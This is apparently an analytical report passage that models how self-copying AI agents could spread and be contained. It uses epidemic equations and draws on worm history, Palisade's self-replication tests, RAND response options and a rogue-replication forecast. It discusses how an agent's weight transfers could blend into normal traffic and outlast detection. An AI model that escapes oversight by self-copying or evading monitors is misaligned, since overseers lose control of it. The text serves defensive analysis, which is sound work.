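If a security team needs five days to respond, the highest safe speed is 37 megabits per second for a 2-terabyte model but only 2.2 megabits per second for a 119-gigabyte model. A small private model is therefore much harder to protect by limiting bandwidth than a large one.

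A limit of a few tens of megabits per second can be workable even for a company with millions of users, because text takes up very little space. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out roughly 32 megabits per second of plain text. The company's other outgoing traffic, such as backups and logs, is probably harder to keep under a limit. Anthropic reports that setting up bandwidth controls forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems.

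Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls its limits on outgoing data experimental and says that the company may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still lists the limits first among its notable controls and describes the weights they protect as "multi-terabyte". The May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap says that early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. The limits are therefore likely to remain important for some time.

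These protections have gaps that matter for self-copying agents. Anthropic designed them to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, and explicitly excludes state programs that target the company and insiders with lasting access to systems that handle the weights. An AI agent that works on those systems every day might resemble such an insider more than an outside thief. The weights also run on cloud services belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic requires equivalent security from its partners, but the examples it published in 2025 do not include bandwidth limits.

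A limit on outgoing data delays or prevents the first copy outside the company, but it doesn't change b in the population model. If the limit fails once and the weights get out, later copies move at the speeds in the table. Even then, few places could run a model of several terabytes, since 2 terabytes of weights need at least 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

### Would anyone notice the traffic?

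Experts told Live Science that such transfers would look suspicious, but Air and colleagues point out that people who work with AI routinely move large models between machines and run them on GPU servers, so a copy's traffic may look like theirs.

Both could be right about different networks. A sudden overnight upload of 119 gigabytes is easy to spot at an accounting firm with no AI staff, but not at a company whose engineers download models every day. The hosts with the best hardware are more likely to be in the second kind of network, so the objection is probably weakest where an agent would spread most easily. A firm with no GPUs has few usable hosts anyway, and many home networks have nobody watching the traffic.

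The number of ordinary transfers matters because security staff can check only so many alarms. Suppose an AI company makes 200 ordinary transfers a day that are each above 10 gigabytes, and an agent makes one a month. If every transfer of that size raises an alarm, the agent causes only about one alarm in 6,000. If the accounting firm makes two ordinary transfers of that size a month, the agent causes one alarm in three.

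The AI company could greatly reduce false alarms by ignoring transfers that follow a known pattern, such as a download from an approved store to a known server. If 99% of its ordinary transfers fit one of these patterns, about 60 a month are left to check, and one alarm in 61 is real. But this helps only if the agent's transfer doesn't also fit a pattern. A parent sending weights to a machine in another company would probably stand out, but a new host's download of a public model from Hugging Face may look just like an engineer's.

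The disagreement therefore depends on how often an agent's transfers resemble ordinary ones, which nobody seems to have measured. Researchers could use traffic records from networks with GPUs to measure how many large transfers happen on a normal day and how predictable they are. They could then add transfers like those in Palisade's experiments, without telling the security staff when, and record how many the staff catch and how quickly. At 1 gigabit per second, the staff would have 16 minutes to stop the transfer of the 119-gigabyte model before it finished, and at 10 gigabits per second about a minute and a half.

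## How does detection change the outcome?

Security staff who miss a transfer can still find the copy it delivered. So far the removal rate m has stood for everything that happens to a copy after it arrives, but defenders can respond in three ways, each of which changes a different term in the model. Shutting down a copy raises m but leaves the host open to another copy. Fixing the host or taking it offline lowers H. Closing an access route, for example by revoking a password, lowers b.

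An owner may do several of these at once. For example, wiping a computer shuts down one copy, and repairing the flaw that let the copy in removes one host. The actions are still worth counting separately because they have very different effects on growth and long-run size.

### What each kind of removal does

The table takes the earlier example, with b = 0.5, 10,000 hosts and copies that know their targets, and compares two removal rates. At m = 0.1, a copy lasts ten hours on average. At m = 0.002, it lasts about three weeks, which is roughly what current figures for ordinary break-ins imply.

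| Change | Doubling time (m = 0.1) | Long-run copies (m = 0.1) | Doubling time (m = 0.002) | Long-run copies (m = 0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 hours | 8,000 | 1.4 hours | 9,960 |
| Shut down copies twice as fast (m doubles) | 2.3 hours | 6,000 | 1.4 hours | 9,920 |
| Fix or withdraw half the hosts (H halves) | 1.7 hours | 4,000 | 1.4 hours | 4,980 |
| Close half the access routes (b halves) | 4.6 hours | 6,000 | 2.8 hours | 9,920 |

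When copies last only ten hours, shutting them down faster, fixing hosts and closing routes all make a real difference. When copies last three weeks, shutting them down twice as fast changes almost nothing, because copies retake the cleaned hosts within hours. In that case, only fixing hosts shrinks the population much, and only closing routes slows its growth much. If copies had to search blindly for hosts, fixing half the hosts would also halve b.

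The model so far lets copies retake a host as soon as its owner has cleaned it. If every owner also repairs the host while cleaning it, the outbreak eventually runs out of vulnerable hosts and ends, even if detection gets no faster, but only after copies have occupied many of them. In the standard epidemic model for diseases that leave people immune, 99.3% of hosts are occupied at some point when b = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and 58% when b is only 1.5 times m.

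### How long intrusions go unnoticed

Security firms measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in an organisation's network before anyone detects it. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for 2023, from a 2024 Mandiant report, and argue that agents that copy themselves in 30 to 60 minutes would spread too fast for any manual response. Fixed Intel gives medians of 11 days for 2024 and 14 for 2025, which Mandiant confirms in its newest report.

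Comparing dwell time with growth is easy if owners remove copies at a constant rate. Half of the copies are then gone after ln 2/m hours, and a population without removals doubles every ln 2/b hours. Dividing one by the other gives

b/m = median lifetime of a copy / doubling time without removals

Removing copies stops growth only if the median copy lasts less than one doubling time. The average lifetime is about 1.44 times the median, so growth would stop at an average lifetime of about 1.44 doubling times, as shown in the last column below.

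| Source of the growth rate | Doubling time | b/m at a 10-day median | b/m at a 14-day median | Average lifetime that stops growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6's success rate in Palisade's tests (81%) | 53 minutes | 270 | 380 | 1.3 hours |
| The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate on the first target (19%) | 3 hours | 80 | 110 | 4.3 hours |
| Qwen copies that had to start the next agent themselves (6%) | 8.6 hours | 28 | 39 | 12 hours |
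| The Toronto worm on its test network | 30 hours | 8 | 11 | 43 hours |

At the fastest rate, defenders would have to find and shut down the average copy within about 80 minutes, but half of all intrusions now go unnoticed for two weeks or more. Even at the slowest rate in the table, b is eleven times as high as m.

These ratios overstate the danger, mainly because the b in each row comes from targets that researchers built to be broken into. The rates measure how fast copies multiply when each has a vulnerable target available. On ordinary networks, most attempts would presumably fail.

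With a 14-day median time to detection and 45 minutes per attempt, the agent population stops growing if fewer than about one attempt in 650 succeeds. If a full attempt takes a day because usable machines are hard to find, the break-even rate is one in 20. That success rate would be impressive against real, defended servers with suitable GPUs, so it is quite possible that b is already below m for today's agents outside the laboratory, although nobody has measured it.

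The dwell-time figures may be too high or too low for AI agents. They cover intrusions that Mandiant investigated, mostly by people who wanted data or money. An agent running a large model on somebody's GPUs uses a lot of electricity and processor time, so the owner might notice it sooner. But dwell time ends when an organisation first notices something, and cleaning every machine takes longer. According to Mandiant, organisations first detected the evidence themselves in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 43% a year earlier, and Fixed Intel reports that an outside party told the victim in 34%. In most of the remaining cases, the victim presumably learned of the intrusion from a ransom demand, which an agent that only copies itself would not send.

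Some intrusions also go undetected for much longer than the median. Mandiant found a median of 122 days for espionage, and the same for North Korean workers hired under false identities. One family of malware that infects network equipment went undetected for nearly 400 days in some cases, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median from 11 days to 14 largely to long intrusions like these.

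This tail matters because growth depends on the average lifetime, which a few long-lived copies can raise a great deal. Suppose that each copy places 0.5 new copies an hour, that nine hosts in ten have alert owners who remove a copy after an hour on average, and that the tenth host keeps its copy for 100 hours. The median copy then lasts about 49 minutes, well below the 83 minutes the population would take to double without removals, so a defender who looked only at the median would expect the population to shrink. But the average copy lasts 10.9 hours and places more than five others, so the alert owners cannot stop the spread even though they remove their own copies quickly.

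Detection has nevertheless become much faster over the past decade. Fixed Intel gives a median of 146 days for 2015, about ten times the present figure. Another tenfold improvement would bring the median down to 34 hours, which is slightly longer than the Toronto worm's doubling time and 38 times the shortest doubling time in the table.

### Why copies don't disappear one by one

All of this assumes that owners find copies independently. Copies that share a provider account already break that assumption, and shared defences break it more widely. Once someone has discovered one copy and found a signature for it, meaning a pattern that identifies the program, security software everywhere can look for that signature. A patch closes the same flaw on every machine where owners install it. Copies are then removed in large batches.

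Ecologists faced the same problem with metapopulations, which are sets of local populations linked by migration. Levins's model treats local extinctions as independent, so a species with many patches is very unlikely to lose them all at once. In 1989 Susan Harrison and James Quinn found that correlated extinctions, such as those caused by a regional drought, can shorten a metapopulation's expected survival considerably. When extinctions are correlated, extra patches add little safety, just as extra provider accounts add little if they all use the same payment card.

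The effect of a shared removal on agents depends heavily on how many copies exist at the time. Suppose a new signature finds and removes 99% of all copies. If there are 50, the chance that none is left is about 60%. If there are 10,000, about 100 survive. If the survivors can return to the same hosts, the population recovers after 6.6 doublings, which take about six hours at the fastest rate in the table and eight days at the Toronto worm's rate. Using a signature once therefore delays a large population only briefly, unless owners also repair the hosts or detection software keeps blocking new copies as they arrive.

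Shared signatures also make the median dwell time a misleading guide to when defenders can start to respond, because defenders need to find only one copy anywhere, and the more copies there are, the sooner that happens. If each copy has the same small chance of discovery per hour, the expected number of discoveries reaches one when the population is about b/m. At the fastest rate and a 14-day median, that is about 380 copies, seven and a half hours after the start. The Toronto worm would reach that point after four and a half days, with about 12 copies.

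This is somewhat optimistic, since it assumes that a copy that arrived ten minutes ago is as likely to be discovered as one that has been running for a week. It also assumes that whoever finds the copy realises there are others. An administrator who thinks it is an ordinary break-in may wipe the machine and tell nobody.

Agents may also be harder than older worms to identify by a single signature. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the copies set themselves up in different ways, so no two installations needed to look alike. All copies of one model do share the same weights file. Software could scan for that file, but if the model is public, the scan would raise the same kind of false alarms as a monitor that watches for large transfers.

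### How fast and how wide a response has to be

Staniford and colleagues' logistic curve for Code Red assumed that nobody repaired a server during the outbreak. In 2002 Zou, Gong and Towsley published what they called a two-factor worm model, which dropped that assumption. Their first factor was people. Owners clean infected machines, and the alarm leads others to protect machines that the worm has not yet reached. Their second factor was congestion, since the worm's own traffic clogged routers and slowed its search. In the notation used here, the model is roughly

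dI/dt = b I S/H − m I

dQ/dt = μ S J

b = b₀ (1 − I/H)^η

S is the number of hosts still open to the worm, and Q is the number that owners have protected in advance. J is the number of hosts the worm has ever occupied, including those since cleaned, and μ measures how strongly owners react to the alarm. The exponent η measures how much the worm slows itself as it spreads.

With these two additions, the number of infected machines rises to a peak and then falls, whereas the simple curve levels off. The model fitted the Code Red data better than earlier ones did. Its most useful feature for agents is J, which never goes down, so owners continue to protect hosts after copies have become rare. Early on, protection has only a small effect. If μ is a tenth of b/H, owners at that stage protect one host for every ten that copies occupy. The congestion factor probably matters less for agents, except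 where many copies share one outgoing connection.

*Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 paper by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, examined how quickly an organised response would have to act, which neither this model nor Code Red itself shows. It divided defences into prevention, which reduces the number of vulnerable machines beforehand; treatment, which cleans and repairs machines during an outbreak; and containment, which blocks traffic between infected machines and others. Moore and colleagues studied only containment because they thought treatment was too slow. After Code Red, it took sixteen days for most owners to repair the flaw, and thousands still had not done so after six weeks. Prevention may have become harder too, since Mandiant now estimates that intruders start using a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch comes out.

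Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each copy trying ten random addresses a second. They ran each simulation at least 100 times and judged a defence by the 95th-percentile outcome, because a few lucky early hits can make a worm spread much faster than average. They counted a defence as fully effective if at most 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

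They compared two ways to block the worm. In one, the system learned the address of each infected machine and told all others to ignore it. This worked only if the system reacted in less than 20 minutes. That limit follows from the search formula. With ten tries a second and those 360,000 machines, a copy needs just under 20 minutes on average to find its next victim. Blocking a machine before then stops it from reproducing, which is the condition b < m again. With a longer delay, the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine.

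In the other scenario, the first detection produced a signature, and every machine blocked all traffic that matched it. The reaction could then take up to two hours, six times as long as in the first scenario. The worm spreads freely until the blocking starts and not at all afterwards, so the time allowed is the time the worm needs to reach 1% of its hosts. The researchers note that this advantage disappears if every copy needs its own signature, which makes the variety among agents' installations a concern.

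The shared signature looks more feasible when applied to agents. Suppose there are a million hosts, the targets are known, and the limit is 10,000 copies. A population growing at the fastest rate in the table reaches that limit in a little under 12 hours. If defenders find the first copy after seven and a half hours, they have about four hours left to recognise what it is and block it everywhere. The Toronto worm would take about 17 days to reach the limit, so defenders who found it after four and a half days would have twelve days left. Ordinary teams could plausibly respond in twelve days, but responding in four hours would require an automatic system.

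A fast response can still fail if too few networks take part. Moore and colleagues simulated the worm's spread on a realistic map of the internet, with a reaction time of two hours. The response fully contained the worm when everyone took part, but when only three quarters of customer networks did, the worm still reached more than 25% of vulnerable machines in a day. Filtering by large internet providers worked much better because most traffic passes through them. When the 40 best-connected providers filtered traffic, fewer than 5% of vulnerable machines became infected.

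Small gaps in filtering mattered more when the worm was faster. At 100 tries a second per copy, the worm infected at least 18% of the machines however quickly the 100 best-connected providers began filtering, even though they covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines. With no defence, a copy would find about 30 victims an hour. With 1.1% of the paths open, it would still find one about every three hours, enough for about eleven doublings in a day. The simulations in effect multiplied b by the share of paths left open, and a small share of a large b can still exceed m.

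The same multiplication helps defenders against agents, because their b is much lower. A filter that covered 98.9% of the paths between hosts would cut even the fastest growth rate in the table to 0.009 per hour, so the population would take more than three days to double. Doubling would then take longer than any plausible response, but the growth rate would still be four times the removal rate at a 14-day median. Without faster detection, the filter would have to cover about 99.7% of the paths to bring b below m. An agent that uses passwords and paid accounts also sends traffic that resembles ordinary use, so a filter that works against Code Red's crude probes might detect far less of the agent's traffic.

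### Responses to an agent that has already spread

If no early response works, a population could reach many networks in many countries before anyone agrees on what to do. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts for that case. Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, considers only measures that the United States could in theory take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. He assumes an AI that poses a catastrophic threat, far beyond anything in the experiments on self-copying. In this model's terms, his options again act on H, b and m.

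The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. This would remove copies and hosts together. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the field tenfold, and the data centres that make the best hosts may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse could also wreck the power grid, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. If a response can target specific sites, Vermeer thinks cutting their electricity would be better.

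Shutting down the internet would lower b. Vermeer examines attacking the systems that route traffic and translate website names, and physically disconnecting the main exchange points and undersea cables, but he doubts that any of these would shut it down completely. The internet has more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of cables, most of the important network operators are probably outside American control, and a capable AI might not depend on the systems that the government could switch off.

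Vermeer stresses that even a complete internet shutdown would leave existing copies running. In the model, b falls to zero and the population declines at the rate m. If owners still found copies at today's pace, a population of 10,000 would halve every 14 days and take about six months to fall to one. Owners would probably be slower, because they would have to coordinate the search without the internet.

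His third option is to release other software against the AI. One version would hunt for copies and delete them, which raises m. The other, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread by itself and use up the computing capacity that the AI needs, leaving it fewer available hosts.

In the patch-occupancy model, suppose that such a competitor can take only free hosts, as the agent does, and that no host holds both. The agent's population grows only while the free share of hosts exceeds m/b, the ratio of its removal rate to its placement rate. The competitor by itself would fill hosts until the free share fell to its own ratio, so it drives the agent out if that ratio is lower. With b = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the agent needs more than a fifth of the hosts to be free. A competitor that places copies twice as fast and disappears at the same rate leaves only a tenth free, and the number of agents eventually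 halves about every 14 hours.

If owners remove agents at m = 0.002, the agent can grow with only 0.4% of hosts free. To stop that growth, the competitor would have to occupy more than 99.6% of hosts, and the agents already in place would keep running until someone found them. Competition therefore works best when removal is already fast, and Vermeer's vermin would do little without the program that hunts for copies. A small program might well spread faster than an agent that carries gigabytes of weights, but it would take over other people's computers, and the owners would have good reason to remove it.

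Vermeer regards both kinds of software as speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too, and that they might not work against a sophisticated opponent. He thinks existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread around the world, and concludes that governments should plan together in advance and, above all, prevent such a spread. In an interview republished from Vox, he complains that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

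An earlier RAND exercise suggests that identifying the attacker could cause a delay that none of these options would shorten. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they first needed to know who was behind the attack. Many judged that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread so widely. They wanted faster technical analysis, sturdier critical infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis. If identifying the attacker took a day, the Toronto worm would double less than once in that time, but a population that doubled every 53 minutes could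 double 27 times if it did not run out of hosts first.

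## Would a shortage of hosts or the difficulty of reaching them set the limit?

A population of agents could stay small because few machines can run them, or because copies rarely get into the machines that can. The difference matters for stopping the spread. Each machine an owner repairs lowers the number of copies if hosts are scarce. If copies rarely reach hosts, millions of suitable machines may have no copy running on them, and agents that got better at reaching those machines could spread to them quickly.

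Botanists face the same question when a plant is rare. Little ground may suit it, or its seeds may seldom reach the ground that does. Botanists can find out which by sowing more seeds and seeing whether more plants grow.

### What happens when ecologists add seeds

Turnbull, Crawley and Rees (2000), in *Are plant populations seed-limited?*, define seed limitation as an increase in population size after seeds are added. If adding seeds produces more plants, poor dispersal or low seed production was limiting the population. Otherwise, the limit is a shortage of microsites, the small patches of ground where a seedling can grow.

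Turnbull and colleagues reviewed two kinds of seed-sowing experiment. When a species was sown where it already grew, about half of the experiments showed seed limitation. When it was sown where it was absent, it came up in at least one place in 53% of the studies. Among the latter studies, those that counted both seedlings and adult plants found seedlings at 64% of sites but adults at only 23%. Seeds can therefore germinate at many sites where the plants do not reach adulthood. Few studies ran long enough to show whether the new plants could sustain a population.

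A later meta-analysis, *Are plant populations seed limited?* (2007), objected to treating a lack of seeds and a lack of suitable conditions as alternative limits. Most species in it were seed-limited, but adding seeds usually had a small effect, and most added seeds never became seedlings. It concluded that the lack of suitable conditions was the stronger limit. Extra seeds helped more on disturbed ground, where newcomers have more room. Myers and Harms (2009) found the same for whole plant communities in 62 experiments, where adding seeds raised the number of species in disturbed communities by 70% more than in undisturbed ones.

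Clark, Poulsen and Levey (2013), in *Roles of Seed and Establishment Limitation in Determining Patterns of Afrotropical Tree Recruitment*, measured how strong each limit was instead of choosing between them. They sowed about 40,000 seeds of five tree species in the Congo Basin, at up to 2,000 times the average natural density, and calculated

E = (seedlings in the sown plot − seedlings in an unsown plot) / seeds added

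E would be 1 if every added seed became a seedling, meaning that only the supply of seeds mattered, and 0 if none did, meaning that only the conditions mattered. On average, 16% of the added seeds had become seedlings after three months, and 6% were living seedlings after two years. Adding seeds made the most difference where almost none fell naturally, and seed limitation weakened as the seedlings aged, so the answer depends on how many seeds already arrive and on when the researchers count the seedlings.

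The limiting factor also depends on the species. *Experimental Evaluation of Seed Limitation in Alpine Snowbed Plants* compared four plant species in the same mountain area. Seed supply limited the most common species, while site conditions limited the rarest.

### The same test for copies

For agents, the test is whether more attempts or more usable hosts would raise the number of copies. Doubling the number of attempts each copy makes per hour, which doubles b, is a better test than releasing a batch of extra copies, because the extra copies would have only a temporary effect. In the earlier example, with 10,000 hosts, b = 0.5 and m = 0.1, the population levels off at 8,000. If somebody added 1,000 copies, the excess would halve about every 1.7 hours, because there are too few free hosts for new copies to replace all those that owners remove.

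The table shows the long-run number of copies with 10,000 hosts and m = 0.1, for three values of b.

| Placement rate b | No change | Twice the attempts | Twice the hosts, known targets | Twice the hosts, blind search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (well above m) | 8,000 | 9,000 | 16,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.11 (just above m) | 900 | 5,500 | 1,800 | 10,900 |
| 0.08 (below m) | 0 | 3,750 | 0 | 7,500 |

When b is well above m, hosts are the limit. Doubling the number of hosts doubles the population, while doubling the attempts increases it by only an eighth. When b is just above m, doubling the attempts increases the population sixfold. When b is below m, copies that know their targets die out however many hosts there are. With known targets, extra attempts matter more than extra hosts if b is less than one and a half times m.

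If copies search blindly, extra hosts both add room and shorten each search. A shortage of hosts therefore also makes them harder to reach, and no experiment could fully separate the two. The number of hosts that stay empty in the long run is mΩ/(sp), which doesn't depend on H. In the first row, it is 2,000 with either 10,000 or 20,000 hosts.

While a population with known targets is small, its growth depends only on how many attempts it makes to reach new hosts. The number of hosts starts to matter when a good share of them is full. At the Toronto worm's pace of one doubling every 30 hours, a population that started from one copy would fill half of 10,000 hosts after about 17 days. Anyone who tested for a shortage before then would conclude that hosts were plentiful.

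### Failed attempts

An agent may also lack the skill to turn an attempt into a copy. Skill affects the success rate p, but it can affect H too.

Suppose an agent tries each of 1,000 machines once and gets a working copy on 100 of them. If every attempt had a 10% chance of success, H is 1,000, and after 20 attempts on each machine the agent would have copies on about 880. If the agent can always get into those 100 machines and never into the rest, H is 100 and repeated attempts gain nothing. One round of attempts can't distinguish these cases, but a second round on the same machines can.

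Palisade's experiments show that taking control of a machine can be easier than producing a working copy on it. Air and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs and Opus 4.5 in all 37, but they produced only 2 and 6 working copies. Opus 4.5 started the model on the target in 26 runs, but in 20 of them the new copy didn't answer. Having more machines to attack would have helped these agents very little, since they failed to produce a working copy on nearly all the ones they controlled. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 took control in 9 of 25 runs and never produced a copy. If its true success rate is zero, neither more attempts nor more hosts would raise the number of copies.

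Counting copies that answer questions is also a bit like counting seedlings, since some may never reproduce. Only copies that can start the next agent themselves, which were rarer in Palisade's tests, resemble plants that have set seed.

### Phone viruses and market share

Mobile phone viruses show how a shortage of hosts can make those hosts hard to reach. Wang, González and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the Spreading Patterns of Mobile Phone Viruses*, simulated two kinds of virus using records of 6.2 million subscribers. The records gave the nearest phone mast for each call and the people each subscriber contacted. One virus spread by Bluetooth to phones within 10 metres. The other took about two minutes to send itself by multimedia message to everyone the phone's owner had contacted in a month.

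Each virus worked on only one operating system, so that system's market share determined how many phones it could infect. The Bluetooth virus eventually reached every susceptible phone, because people carry their phones past one another. This took several months at a market share of 1%. At 30%, the virus reached 85% of susceptible phones in a few hours and 99.8% in less than a week. When the market share was halved, the virus took about 50% longer to reach a given fraction of susceptible phones.

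The message virus stopped within hours, often after reaching few phones. If an operating system is rare, most of its users' contacts have phones that run other systems, so the susceptible phones form small groups with no links between them. Wang and colleagues found that a large connected group appears only when the system's market share exceeds about 9.5%. The most common smartphone system then ran on only about 3% of all phones, which they considered the main reason no major outbreak had happened.

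By the sowing test, this virus is short of hosts, even though it never reaches most susceptible phones. It already sends itself to every number it has, so more attempts would not help it spread, but more phones with the right operating system would connect the isolated groups of susceptible phones. The threshold follows roughly from c, the number of new machines that each newly reached machine gives access to. If only some phones are susceptible, c falls in proportion to their share, and spread stops when c drops below 1. A threshold of 9.5% therefore suggests that c is about 10.5 when every phone is susceptible.

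Above the threshold, a virus that used both routes spread about three times as fast as the message virus. Below it, the virus could still spread slowly by Bluetooth, so adding a second route removed the ceiling even though the number of phones stayed the same.

The study was a simulation that did not include the cleaning of infected phones. Northeastern University, where the researchers worked, later cited news reports of more than a million infected smartphones in China as a sign that the prediction had come true. That number alone is weak evidence for a threshold, because testing for one would also require knowing the operating system's market share and how the virus spread.

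An agent that needs a GPU could face the same threshold. If each machine gives access to 20 others and 2% of them have a suitable GPU, each copy reaches only 0.4 new hosts on average, and the chain soon ends. But an agent running elsewhere can use a password it finds on a machine too weak to run it, whereas the virus cannot spread through a phone with the wrong system. If the agent can reach new hosts through weak machines, c goes back up to 20 and the rarity of GPUs no longer splits the network into disconnected parts. The threshold therefore applies mainly to agents that can act only from machines that hold the full model.

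### Witty, 2004

Scarce hosts can also be easy to reach if the search is fast enough. On 19 March 2004, the Witty worm began infecting computers that ran firewall products from one company, Internet Security Systems. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimate that about 12,000 computers were vulnerable, or one in every 360,000 internet addresses. The worm infected most of them in about 45 minutes.

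Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) report that the Witty worm infected more than 12,000 machines in 75 minutes. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a blog post for the security company F-Secure, considered 12,000 too low, because many machines broke down before outsiders could see them and others sat behind further firewalls. Even several times as many hosts would have been a very sparse population.

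Witty tried random addresses as fast as each machine's connection allowed. At the peak, the average infected machine made 970 tries a second, enough for an early copy to find a vulnerable computer about every six minutes. At Code Red's rate of about six tries a second, finding one would have taken nearly 17 hours.

The outbreak included something like a seed-addition experiment. It had 110 infected machines after ten seconds and 160 after thirty, far more than one copy could have found by chance, so Shannon and Moore conclude that whoever released it had a list of targets or already controlled some machines. At the peak search rate, b is about 9.8 per hour. A logistic curve with that rate reaches 90% of 12,000 hosts in about 40 minutes with 160 founders, close to what happened, and in about 70 minutes with one. The extra founders therefore shortened the spread by about half an hour but did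 not increase the final number of infected machines, as expected when hosts are the limit.

Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. Witty infected about a sixth of that minimum because few machines ran the software it exploited. Nearly all the vulnerable machines caught the worm, although their users were careful enough to run a firewall and a repaired version had come out the day before. Shannon and Moore point out that users of uncommon software had previously thought they were fairly safe. The worm also damaged its hosts by overwriting parts of their disks, and half of them had stopped transmitting after twelve hours.

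An agent couldn't easily match this performance, because Witty needed only a fraction of a second and one small packet for each try. If an agent spent a minute examining each random address, it would need about 250 days on average to find one of 12,000 hosts. If it first narrowed the list with ordinary software, the search could be much shorter, and the time to enter and set up each host would matter more. Scarcity therefore protects better against an agent that searches slowly than it did against Witty, but it is hard to say how much better.

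### Where researchers expect the bottleneck

Air and colleagues expect reachable, vulnerable GPU servers to be hard to find, because only a small share of the servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, and an agent could break into only some of those. They think searching at scale would probably need better scaffolding than they used. However, they expect the number of possible targets to grow as capable models shrink and more organisations install GPUs.

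Anthropic's tests on cheap devices suggest that the limit is instead the size of capable models. The two positions are compatible because they concern different machines. GPU servers can hold a capable model but are hard to find and enter, while cheap devices are numerous and often badly protected but can't hold one.

Both experiments resemble seed addition. Several models produced copies when Palisade supplied easy targets, so a lack of such targets could well be what limits agents elsewhere. The small models in Anthropic's experiment failed even when given unprotected devices, so better access would not have helped them.

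### A scenario with 100,000 copies

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a scenario in which neither a shortage of hosts nor the difficulty of reaching them limits spread for long. It is a variant of *AI 2027*, an earlier story-like forecast from the AI Futures Project. A developer releases a capable open-source model in mid-2026, and people launch copies of it, many with start-up money. The number of copies grows to about 100,000 by November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

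These figures imply growth that starts fast and then slows. Ten copies on 1 July would have to double about every nine days to reach 100,000 by 1 November. If the next tenfold increase takes until April, the population would have to double only every six or seven weeks, and in the last step it doubles about every four months. Growth slows in this way when a population nears its ceiling, but also when it faces growing resistance. In the scenario, governments start to monitor computing capacity and require cloud companies to check their customers' identities. Ånestrand writes that in November the population has not yet reached "saturation", the point where various bottlenecks make further growth difficult.

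The agents in the scenario partly solve the problem of access by paying for computing power. About 70% of them work to earn an income, and they spend most of it on more computing power. Air and colleagues put the price of renting an A100, which can run the 27-billion-parameter model, at $1 to $2 an hour. If each copy rented its own, 100,000 copies would spend $2.4 to $4.8 million a day, and a million would spend roughly $9 to $18 billion a year. Some could share a chip or use stolen capacity, but a population of this size would need large earnings, and finding willing customers could be harder than finding machines.

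By mid-October 2026, none of the studies and incidents described so far included a population of agents that kept itself going outside a test. If 100,000 copies were running on hijacked machines, and organisations detected them as slowly as they detect ordinary intruders, with a median of 14 days, there would be about 5,000 discoveries a day, and it is hard to see how so many would go unreported. Even if nine in ten copies were on rented machines, where no owner has a break-in to notice, there would still be about 500 a day. A hidden population of 100 is much harder to rule out, since it would lead to at most about five discoveries a day, which administrators might mistake for ordinary break-ins.

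The forecast still had a few weeks to run at that point, but a single copy released in mid-October would have to double about every 2.7 days to reach 100,000 copies by the end of November. The Toronto worm doubled faster than that, but only on a test network full of weaknesses.

The scenario probably went wrong first on capability. It assumes that an open model can copy itself and survive in the real world by the middle of 2026, but in Palisade's tests, published in May 2026, open-weight models rarely managed to start the next agent themselves, even though the targets had no defences. Another possible reason is that few agents are trying to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate in its tests, even though success on its self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This isn't direct evidence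 against the scenario, because it assumes that people launch most of the agents on purpose. But if nobody has released a capable agent, the population would still be zero.

### Could rogue agents be shut out of the chip supply?

If agents could pay for machines, the limit on their spread would depend on how many chips governments and companies could keep from them. In an online debate among people who work on AI safety in 2024, one side thought that stealing money would be hard to prevent but that buying computing power with it would be fairly easy to stop. They argued that agents leave more traces as they do more work, and that a world able to agree to slow AI development could also agree to cut off rogue agents.

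The other side replied that many chips are already in private hands and nobody tracks them. The week before, one participant had rented three machines with eight H100s each without any identity check. Controls in the United States and allied countries would also leave gaps if a few other countries kept looser rules. Agents spread over dozens or hundreds of separate groups could then be as hard to eliminate as insurgent or hacker networks.

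The two sides disagreed mainly about whether governments could get rid of the last few agents. The participant who argued most fully that such agents would be hard to eliminate didn't expect them to get even 5% of all GPUs. He thought the world could keep them out of most of the supply, and that their position would worsen as newer chips came under stricter control.

In the population model, chip controls lower H, but removing the last copies requires m to exceed b. If there were four million H100-equivalents and agents could get 1% of them, their 40,000 chips could run 40,000 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, but only 1,600 copies of a 2-terabyte model that needs 25 chips. The participants also considered a model of about 10 terabytes spread over 20 eight-chip machines, and estimated that an ordinary data-centre connection would be just about fast enough to link them. Each copy would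 use 160 chips, so 40,000 chips could hold 250 copies. Controls that still allow thousands of weak agents could therefore limit the most capable ones to a few hundred.

### The limit today

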